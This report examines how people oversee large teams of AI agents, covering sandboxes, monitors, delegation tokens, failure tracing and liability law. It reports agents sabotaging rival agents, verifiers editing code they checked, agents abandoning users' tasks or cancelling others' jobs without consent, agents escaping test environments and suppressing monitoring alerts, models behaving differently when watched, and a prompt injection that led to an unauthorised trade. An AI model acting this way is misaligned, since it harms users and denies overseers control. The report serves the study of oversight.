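The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a larger team, because the November agents also ran on a newer model and had a head start. They received the final theorem and 59 milestones toward it, the definitions these used, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 smaller results that the September agents had already proved. Much of the human direction had therefore moved from the run into the brief, where people supplied the outline of the solution, as they had for MAKER's puzzle.

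The lead could not have managed 999 helpers directly. If it had dealt with them one at a time, it would have had 1 minute and 43 seconds for each in the entire run. Instead, the agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. This also kept the helpers' reports from all going into the lead's context window. But it meant much of the coordination took place among the helpers.

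### Four layers of oversight

No person could have kept up with the agents' output either. At about 5 tokens a second, the reading speed that Long and colleagues cite, one person would need nearly 13 years of nonstop reading to get through it. Anthropic relied on four automatic layers instead.

The first was a sandbox. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which had no internet access and could connect only to a gateway that passed on requests to the model, the repository and the database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. This is stricter than Claude Code's auto mode, where most edits inside the project go ahead unchecked. A separate monitor reviewed every action afterwards, and a grader checked each proof that an agent submitted to the shared main branch.

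Martin and colleagues say that no single layer is enough to contain a team of agents, and Anthropic's recent experience illustrates this. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. A sandbox that everyone believes is closed may be open, so it helps if another layer examines what the agent tries to do.

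The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted a similar arrangement after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing only after tightening internet access, introducing real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests.

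### What the proof checker guarantees

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and from results it has already accepted, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. Control loss, in Williamson's sense, can therefore reduce the team's output without corrupting it. If a helper misunderstood its assignment, the team might lose time or end up with a gap, but Lean could not accept a false statement as a theorem because of the mistake.

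Random checks would probably miss a single bad step in a proof of nearly two million lines, but Lean checks every step. AI reviewers are much less reliable. *TeamBench* (2026), which tested teams built from 13 models, found that agents assigned as verifiers accepted many failing submissions.

A person still has to check that the agents proved the right statement. This takes a minute for the final theorem, which is a short formula about whole numbers. A mistake in defining some advanced object along the way would not make the final result wrong, because its proof still has to pass Lean's check. But such a mistake can change what a milestone states, so the agents could prove the milestone as written without proving the intended result. Lean also lets authors leave a placeholder where a proof is missing, or add an assumption as a new axiom, so any grader has to reject submissions that depend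 on either.

The checker guarantees nothing about how the agents behaved. If a helper had deleted another's work or escaped its sandbox and then submitted a valid proof, Lean would have accepted the proof. *TeamBench* gives a small measurement of how differently agents can behave while getting the same results. It compared teams in which software permissions kept each agent to its role with teams in which only the instructions did. Both kinds of team passed equally often, but under instructions alone, the verifiers tried 3.6 times as often to edit the code they were supposed to be checking.

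That is why the other three layers exist, and why the developer with the test server can't borrow much from this case. She could have software confirm that an attack works, but she can't write "find the vulnerabilities and leave the customer records alone" as a statement for Lean to check.

### Tests in place of proof

Most software comes with tests rather than proofs. In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, as he discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He wanted to eliminate recurring bugs in which the program uses memory after releasing it or never releases it. Zig programmers have to write most of the code to release memory by hand, while Rust releases it automatically.

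The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner divided 64 agents into four groups, each with its own working copy of the code. The agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and every change went through two reviews for faults before they committed it. Sumner had barred them from running slow commands, including Rust's build tool, and the translated code did not compile. The agents then needed about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors. The reviews had therefore missed errors that the compiler found as soon as someone ran it.

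Nobody could review more than a million new lines by hand. Sumner trusts them mainly because of a test suite with a million assertions, which works whatever language Bun is written in (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude Code has run on the translated version since 17 June and few users noticed the change, which is good evidence that the port works in ordinary use.

It is evidence of a different kind from a proof, though. If a program has a failure rate of *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

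(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. A million passes would therefore suggest a failure rate below about three in a million. But this holds only for tests drawn at random from the ways people use the program, and programmers write tests for the cases they have thought of. Bun's earlier bugs show what this leaves out. The team already ran its tests with a memory-error detector on every change, and fed the program random input around the clock. It still had to fix crashes that occurred only when, for example, a piece of user code closed a data stream in the middle of handling an error.

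Rust's compiler closes part of the gap. It rejects code that uses memory after releasing it, no matter who wrote the code, except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe. This works like a proof of one narrow property, but it does not establish that Bun does what its users expect.

Even with tests, people also have to decide what to release and which changes to accept. Piirainen reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Sumner announced version 1.4 for 7 July, but it was still not out on 17 August. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that the number of open change proposals from the project's bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Both writers are critics of the project, and an open proposal is not a defect, but the backlog suggests that the agents were writing changes faster than people could accept or reject them. In one month the bot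 made about 20 commits for each of Sumner's.

### When agents deal with each other

An overseer who follows a delegation chain reads about a parent agent, its child and the child's child. A team of 1,000 agents has 999 links between the lead and a helper, but 499,500 possible pairs of agents, and any two agents that share a database or code repository can affect each other.

Contact between agents can be useful. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how 45 agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings, and sent them to a separate agent for a final decision. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings were outside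 the directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods used about as many tokens per finding. The group did well partly because its agents chose where to look, which also makes it harder for an overseer to know in advance what they will access.

Agents that run on the same model also tend to do the same thing at the same time. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 gave their code branches the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second, and in one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Someone reading a single agent's transcript might mistake such a program for mere persistence.

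In a simulated market, agents that each sold goods for their own profit agreed on minimum prices by the third round if they had a private channel. When Anthropic removed the channel, they used the public listings to match prices to the penny. Cutting off messages therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will act independently.

Groups can also ignore what one member knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts all four shared favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the better one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. As for the developer's warning, even if one reviewer learned that the test server held customer records, telling the others might not be enough.

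The most hostile behaviour came from an experiment with three agents and no malicious instructions. Each agent had to translate the same program into a different language on the same machine, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. In most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all.

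In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by holding a speed contest between their versions, and the losers gave up the job their users had set them. This was sensible, but it was also a problem because no user had agreed to it. In many of the other truces, the agents asked a person to step in.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each person

The three translators served people who wanted different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied similar but milder conflicts in 77 scenarios with five models. Simulated users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served all the users. In another, each user had an agent, and the agents could message one another.

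| What the users shared | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The first two rows show the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. The third shows the number of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs. In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the team did.

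With the computing budget, larger teams did worse partly because most of their agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an overseer who judged only the group's result would have preferred them.

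The group orders show most clearly what an overseer can miss by reading one branch at a time. In 94% to 99% of completed orders and bookings, the user's request had been sent to the agent that placed the order. But it had reached that agent's context before the order was placed only 47% to 67% of the time. The sender's transcript shows a delivered message and the buyer's shows a reasonable order, so an overseer has to compare the timestamps in both to see what went wrong.

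Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting, but no general one. When software blocked checkout until the buyer had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. Letting only a lead agent check out barely helped. In the computing-budget setting, a lead agent told to rank jobs by value brought teams of four and eight above the coordinator, but not teams of sixteen. In the clinic setting, stricter instructions to every agent raised Opus 5's result to 95.3%.

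Claude models judged whether an agent had consent, and nobody compared their judgements with a person's. The users also had competing wishes, whereas the Fermat agents shared one goal and gained nothing by spoiling each other's proofs. A tree of agents serving a single developer falls between these cases, because its agents share her goal but may still compete for the same files and machine.

### Monitoring the whole team

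A monitor that reviews one action at a time can miss harm that several agents cause together. In the security review, one agent might note the test server's address in a shared file, a second might record a password it found, and a third might use both. The first two actions are routine. A monitor needs the records of all three agents and the shared file to connect the three actions.

The Fermat team's design makes such records easier to collect, because agents could reach outside their sandboxes only through the gateway, which carried all traffic to the shared repository and database. The volume of records is harder to deal with. If each of 1,000 agents took 500 actions and a monitor wrongly flagged 0.4% of them, the rate at which auto mode's checker blocks ordinary actions, someone would have to review 2,000 false alarms.

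Anthropic ran into both difficulties when it looked for more cases like its four security incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four. It missed the other because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of subagents. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A scan of that size is feasible, but this one came months after some of the events and could find only incidents that showed signs of internet access.

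Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. Developers typically have one advanced model watch another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's tests indicate that several of the properties this depends on are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. AISI still considers monitors useful.

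If less of the reasoning is visible, a monitor has to rely more on what agents do and what they send one another, so it is important to know every channel they use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages on an unapproved board. A monitor that read only the approved channels would have missed all 70,000 of their messages and files.

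## Recording who authorised what along the chain

If the developer discovers that an agent attacked her test server, the transcripts can show her which agent ran the command but may not show who gave it permission, especially if part of the chain ran at another company. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that agents record who gave permission as they work, with a signed statement at every link in the chain.

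### Why the first delegator cannot watch the third agent

The framework is designed for a market in which agents hire other agents, often across company boundaries. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A has no agreement with C, so C owes A no progress reports. B may keep C's identity from A. A and C may also use different monitoring software, and C may be handling private data.

Each agent is therefore accountable for the agent it delegated to. B checks C's work and writes a short report, for example that the subtask is complete, scored 0.87 for quality and used five GPU-hours. B signs the report cryptographically so that others can confirm that B wrote it and that nobody has altered it. B then sends this signed report, called an attestation, to A. When B delivers the finished job, it also passes on the attestations from further down the chain. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked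 C's. Since A relies on B's checking, the framework suggests that an outside body certify it.

With these attestations, an investigator could trace a harmful act back along the chain to the original request and see who accepted the work at each link. But a signature shows only who made a statement, not whether it is true. If C skipped half its files and B didn't notice, A would receive a false report with a valid signature.

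*Intelligent AI Delegation* also warns about agents that pass on requests without question. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. Current models have a wide zone, since they generally comply with anything their safety rules don't forbid. A small misunderstanding can then pass all the way down a long chain, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router". The paper says agents should notice when a request is allowed but ambiguous, and challenge it or ask a person.

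In the security review, the bottom-layer agent could ask whether the test server holds real data. Frequent questions would cause the same fatigue as approval prompts, so the framework would reserve them for uncertain or critical steps. But an agent that never received the developer's warning may not treat the step as uncertain.

Under another of the framework's rules, agents should delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result, and should otherwise keep splitting it until somebody can verify each part. This rule suits findings that come with a test, but splitting tasks adds handovers.

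### Permissions that can only shrink

A delegation token is a small signed file that an agent presents when it asks for access. It names the person, the agent acting for that person, the permitted actions and an expiry time. The token limits what the agent can do, whatever its instructions are. When an agent delegates part of its task, it also passes on a narrower token. The agent can remove permissions but cannot add any.

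Suppose the developer starts her review at 2 pm and allows four hours for it.

| Holder of the token | May read | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The whole repository | 6.00 pm |
| Upload reviewer | The uploads folder | 3.00 pm |
| Verifier | One file in that folder | 2.30 pm |

If the verifier asks for the payments code, the software that guards the repository refuses. If the reviewer had given the verifier until 8 pm, access would still end at 3 pm, because the software applies every restriction added along the way. Let *P*ᵢ be the set of actions allowed after *i* handovers and *R*ᵢ the set that the latest restriction allows. Then

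*P*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *R*ᵢ,

so each agent's permissions lie inside its parent's.

Macaroons, one format for such tokens, use a chain of signatures to stop anyone from removing a restriction. The issuer computes the first signature, *s*₀, from a secret key and the token's identifier. An agent that adds restriction *r*ᵢ replaces the old signature with

*s*ᵢ = *H*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

where *H* is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The verifier receives *s*₂ but not *s*₁, so it can add a third restriction but cannot undo the second. The issuer knows the key, recomputes the whole series and accepts the token only if the last signature matches.

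Expiry limits the harm even if nobody notices a problem, but someone who does notice can revoke the token sooner. If the developer becomes suspicious of the upload reviewer at 2.20 pm, she can cancel its token and every token derived from it while the payments review continues. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes cancelling tokens along the chain automatically when monitoring flags suspicious behaviour. But revocation works only if the software guarding the repository looks up which tokens are still valid. If it checks only signatures and expiry times, the verifier can keep reading until 2.30 pm.

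Tokens could solve the problem of the lost warning, because agents further down the chain can't receive a permission that the developer never granted, even if a prohibition is lost in a handover. If the developer's token doesn't cover the test server, no agent below her has permission to use it. But an agent testing for vulnerabilities is trying to get in without permission, so the server's own checks may not stop it. Something between the agent and the server has to enforce the limit, as the gateway did for the team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

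Narrow permissions also hinder good work. A verifier tracing where a file name comes from will probably need access to more than one file. In Cloudflare's reviews, about 9% of the tasks arose because an agent found something interesting outside its assignment. Under strict tokens, such an agent would have to ask its parent for wider access, and the parent might have to ask in turn.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding delegation to the login systems websites already use, through three linked tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, which authorises that agent to act within stated limits and includes an expiry time or a way to revoke the token.

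Few users can write exact limits, so a model would translate a plain instruction, such as "allow this project's folders but not the financial ones", into rules that software can enforce, and the user would review them. South and colleagues consider plain-language limits too unreliable on their own, but they admit that users may miss errors in the translation.

The paper applies the same idea between agents. For example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for data and describes the user's limits in ordinary language. The accounting agent replies with the exact access it believes it has, such as read-only use of two columns in a table, and either the user or the first agent approves. This would catch a misunderstanding at that handover. But if the first agent has already omitted one of the user's limits, it will approve access without that limit, so the user's own approval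 is a more reliable check.

### What the token exchange standard records

South and colleagues build on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give one online service limited access to their data on another. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can exchange one OAuth token for another before it calls the next service. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the user. In delegation, it names both the user and the program acting for her, and it can list the earlier programs in the chain, each nested inside the next. The verifier's token could name the developer as its subject and the verifier as the current actor, with the reviewer and the orchestrator nested inside.

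An investigator can use that list as a history, but the standard forbids services from using it to decide on access. Services may consider only the token's main contents and the current actor, so a service that distrusts the reviewer could not refuse the verifier for that reason.

The standard allows the new token to be narrower than the old one but does not require it. Revoking the old token doesn't automatically revoke the new one, so if the developer revoked the orchestrator's token, the verifier's could still work until it expired. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts only a minute, which keeps that period short.

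### What is in use and what is only proposed

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that *RFC 8693* has no common rules for preserving and validating the whole delegation path across several exchanges, and proposes six ways to do it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents that act for people across organisations. Both are drafts for a standard.

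Tokens whose permissions an agent can narrow by itself exist, but identity providers, the companies that issue and check logins, have been slow to adopt them. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) reports that in March 2026 no major provider natively supported Macaroons or Biscuits, two such token formats. Kolhe works for Okta, one of these providers, and has an interest in selling the remedy, but the admission reflects poorly on the industry.

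| Means of limiting or recording authority | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth permission across one handover | In use |
| Token exchange with a list of earlier actors | Published standard, but the list is only for information |
| Tokens that any holder can narrow | Formats exist, without native support from major identity providers |
| Validation of the whole path across exchanges | Drafts |
| Linked user, agent and delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | Proposal |
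| Attestations at every link (*Intelligent AI Delegation*) | Proposal |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources and identified five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes:

- A credential cannot establish what an agent intends.
- No deployed protocol can prove, at the third or fourth handover, which person authorised which agent to do what.
- An operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent on one credential, and an attacker can take over an agent while its credential stays valid.
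- Organisations set rules for agents they cannot observe, and strict rules push employees towards unapproved agents that leave no logs.
- The cost of checking credentials for very large numbers of agents is unknown.

The second gap matters most when a chain spans more than one company. Within one product, the software that starts the agents can record each agent's parent, as OpenClaw does. The developer can rely on that record as long as nobody edits or deletes it.

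When several agents share an access key, a service's access log may not even record which of them acted. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared keys, and only 24.4% reported full visibility into what agents send one another.

### When one agent relays another's approval

Where software doesn't enforce the chain of authority, a model has to judge what other agents tell it about approvals. Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, if an agent relays an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, which is weaker than an approval. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, particularly when the action is harmful or irreversible. The constitution adds that authority to approve cannot expand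 as it passes down a chain.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, gives no authority by default to text in tool results, attached files or quotations. A model should treat instructions there as information, unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. When a subagent's report reaches its parent as a tool result, the subagent has no authority under this rule to give the parent orders.

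Tasks passed down the chain are harder to handle, because delegation only works if a subagent accepts its parent's instructions. If the reviewer tells the verifier that the developer has approved attacks on the test server, Anthropic's rule says the verifier should look for confirmation. But the verifier can't see the developer's conversation and usually can't ask her, so it can only refuse or report its doubt to the reviewer. A token signed by the developer would show whether she had granted access, without anyone having to trust the reviewer. The written rules, like the labels on reports in Claude Code, guide a model's judgement, and a model can misapply them.

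### Tracing a failure afterwards

Records of authority show who passed a task to whom, but any agent along the way may be at fault for a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could identify the agent at fault. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, experts marked the earliest mistake that, if avoided, would have turned the failure into a success, and a model then had to name the agent that made it and the step where it occurred.

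Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent and was right 53.5% of the time. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first apparent mistake worked best for finding the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. Random guesses would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero.

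People found the work difficult too. The three experts spent 84 hours on it, nearly half an hour per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

Methods from 2026 do considerably better. *FALAT* (2026) searches along the dependencies between steps, *ASCon* (2026) combines evidence about each step with evidence about each agent's behaviour, and *BLADE* (2026) audits how agents used information.

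| Method | Test data | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each | Both kinds of team | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT* | Teams built by an algorithm | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Teams built by hand | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| *ASCon* | Several task areas | 81.6% | 63.9% |
| *BLADE* | Average of five data sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't rank the methods. High scores can also come from how the test data are built. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on one set of retail tasks, a rule that always blamed the last step was right 96% of the time. Many of those failures were omissions, and it isn't obvious when an omission happens. A model acting as judge did better when told to date an omission from the point where the agent gave up.

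The developer's warning was also lost through omission, when the orchestrator left it out of a task. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive mistake may be the orchestrator's, even though an agent three layers down ran the command. These methods also start from a known failure, and nobody would have had a reason to use them on the security review, because its findings were correct. They would also have to pick the responsible agent from 156 in the review, compared with five in the hand-built team in Zhang and colleagues' data.

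An approximate answer can still save an investigator time. *DeFA* (2026) reran the step-by-step method and found that it came within three steps of the mistake in 59% to 61% of cases, which leaves at most seven steps to read. Zhang and colleagues also found that their methods, though unreliable on single failures, correctly identified which agent in a team was most often at fault. That is useful for improving a system, but it is weak evidence for blaming one agent, or its owner, for a particular loss.

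### What a valid signature leaves open

Even complete records of authority would not show that an action was wise or that the person wanted it. Kolhe describes a demonstration in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent hid instructions in its answer, and the assistant bought ten shares without the user seeing the order. Kolhe recommends narrower tokens, so that a research agent's attempt to trade would fail, but in this case the assistant placed the order. If the assistant had permission to trade, its token would have been valid, and narrowing the research agent's token would not have prevented the purchase.

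Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about stronger technology. Secure hardware can confirm that an agent is running the right code, and a cryptographic proof can confirm that it was allowed to open a database, even while the agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions to copy out the contents. Both checks are correct, but neither covers why the agent acted.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. Suppose the developer's team runs all its tests on the test server, so she includes the server in the orchestrator's token. Every agent below passes that permission on correctly, and the one that attacks the server does so with permission she signed. The record would accurately name her as the person who authorised access, although she had only meant to allow ordinary tests. Whether she is liable for the damage would then be a legal question.

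*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that a chain could halt at agreed points until the person renews its authority. That would help if she could see from the request that an agent was about to attack the test server. If she saw only that verification was ready to continue, she would probably sign without learning about the attack.

### Reports that win approval and reports that inform

Lumbroso calls language "cybernetic" when it is meant to get somebody to act, and "epistemic" when it is meant to improve somebody's understanding in a way they can check. Both uses are legitimate. The danger is a report that looks like an explanation but serves only to get the work approved.

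Lumbroso gives the example of an agent that reports settling a conflict between two versions of some code by keeping the newer one. That report could be honest or a way to avoid questions. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, a reader can check whether that is true. The reason would also have been different if the older version had been the right one to keep.

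Some evidence suggests that people need this help. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In later work, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

Lumbroso therefore proposes that agents state, with every consequential choice, the condition under which they would have chosen differently. The agent in the security review might write: "I attacked the test server because it holds only invented data. With real records on it, I would have used a local copy." The developer would spot the false premise at once, and so would any agent that had read her warning. Neither could spot it in an attestation that the subtask is complete with a quality score of 0.87.

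An agent can make up a condition as easily as a reason, so Lumbroso adds a test. A second reader, who sees only the record, predicts whether the choice would change if some fact were different. The agent's model then gets the original task twice without the record, once unchanged and once with the new fact. In this example, the new fact would be that the server holds customer data. If the agent attacks the server anyway, the stated condition may not have affected its original choice. A mismatch can also come from missing context or inconsistent model behaviour, so Lumbroso treats it as a reason to investigate. A change that ought to make no difference, such as a new colour scheme for the shop, serves as a control.

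The extra runs cost money, so Lumbroso recommends testing only a sample of decisions. The original task must be preserved word for word, and the rerun must use the same version of the model. If the agent carries out attacks, the rerun also needs a sealed copy of the environment to avoid repeating the harm. How often people approve reports that would fail such a test is still unknown. Approval rates can't show this, because an approval looks the same whether or not the person understood the report.

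## Who answers in law for what a subagent does

A complete record of authority could show that the developer allowed access to the test server, but the law may hold someone else responsible, or several parties at once. Suppose that during her security review, the shop's orchestrator starts the upload reviewer as before, but the reviewer then starts a testing agent on an outside firm's service. The testing agent attacks the server, which the shop rents, and also wipes the order records of a florist who rents space on the same machine.

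The florist could seek compensation from the shop that put the agents to work, the company that made the model, or the testing firm. The agents can't pay, because the law doesn't treat them as persons who can own property or be sued. Giving them something to lose wouldn't obviously help. DeBardeleben (2026) warns in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an agent with a stake in its own survival might hide its defects or resist shutdown to keep its authority.

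### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The human oversight rules in Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A security review of a web shop's code is almost certainly not high-risk, so neither article would apply to the florist's case. Both would apply to a similar chain that ranked job applicants, and the employer's oversight duties would matter if an outside service's agent checked references and wrongly reported that an applicant had lied.

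Article 14 requires the provider, which puts the system on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight measures must match the system's risks and degree of autonomy, so a system whose agents start other agents presumably needs stronger ones.

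Article 26 covers the deployer, here the employer, which uses the system under its own authority. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, much longer than Claude Code keeps transcripts by default. But this duty covers only logs under the employer's control, and the logs of the agent that checked the references are on another company's computers.

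Neither article mentions an agent that starts another agent. If the whole tree counts as one system, the provider of the orchestrator must make sure people can oversee an agent at another company. If the outside agent is a separate system, its own provider has that duty, and it is unclear whether the employer, the service or both are using it under their authority. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of the tools and services built into it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The provider is unlikely to have such an agreement with a service that the orchestrator picks halfway through a job.

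Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states both backed moving the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, neither article would bind an employer whose agents wronged an applicant in December 2026. Once they apply, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for a breach, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't give the applicant a claim for damages, so she would have to rely on other law.

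### Singapore's voluntary framework

Under Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. The framework asks them to divide responsibilities in advance, among their own staff and with outside parties such as model developers and tool suppliers.

The framework also recommends that organisations set checkpoints where a person must approve actions, especially irreversible or high-stakes ones, and audit whether this oversight works. For multi-agent systems, it recommends testing the agents together as well as individually, because their interaction can produce failures that no agent shows on its own.

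Under these provisions, the shop should have named the person who answers for the review, agreed on limits with the testing firm, and required approval before any attack that could delete data. The testing firm's agent would have to get that approval from someone at another company, because the person who knows about the server works at the shop. The approval would protect the florist only if that person read the request more carefully than most people read permission prompts.

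The framework is voluntary, so the shop would not be fined for ignoring it. The florist could not sue for a breach of it either, but a court might still treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company does.

### California's limit on blaming the agent

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Lotz (2026) notes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The law covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm. The model maker developed it, and the shop and the testing firm both used it, so none of them can use this defense.

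The florist would still have to prove her case against each of them, for example by showing that the company was careless and that this caused her loss. AB 316 still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. The shop can argue that the testing firm should have barred destructive attacks, but not that the agent decided for itself to attack.

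Cases will be harder when a company says nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. The law allows this argument about foreseeability, even though it is close to the forbidden argument about autonomy. The shop could hardly use it here, because the developer's warning shows that she foresaw the danger. The florist's lawyer would ask why she left the warning as a remark in a conversation instead of making it a rule that software enforces.

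California's ordinary rules then determine who pays how much. Suppose the florist lost $100,000 in business, and a court puts 50% of the fault on the shop, 30% on the testing firm and 20% on the model maker. For economic losses like these, she can generally collect the full $100,000 from any one of them, and that company has to recover the others' shares. If the testing firm is bankrupt, the other two companies bear its share of the loss.

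### California's suit against OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes how a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. California sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also allows for up to 100 other defendants whom the state has not yet identified.

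In the suit, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and so broke California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The state also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers the community at large.

Much of California's complaint against OpenAI concerns oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had left their test environment in the weeks before the Hugging Face hack, and that the company learned of the hack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside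 the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices at issue. It also asks for civil penalties, which the unfair competition law caps at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 for each defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could instead count many more violations, for instance one for each person who received a misleading statement. Even then, the orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

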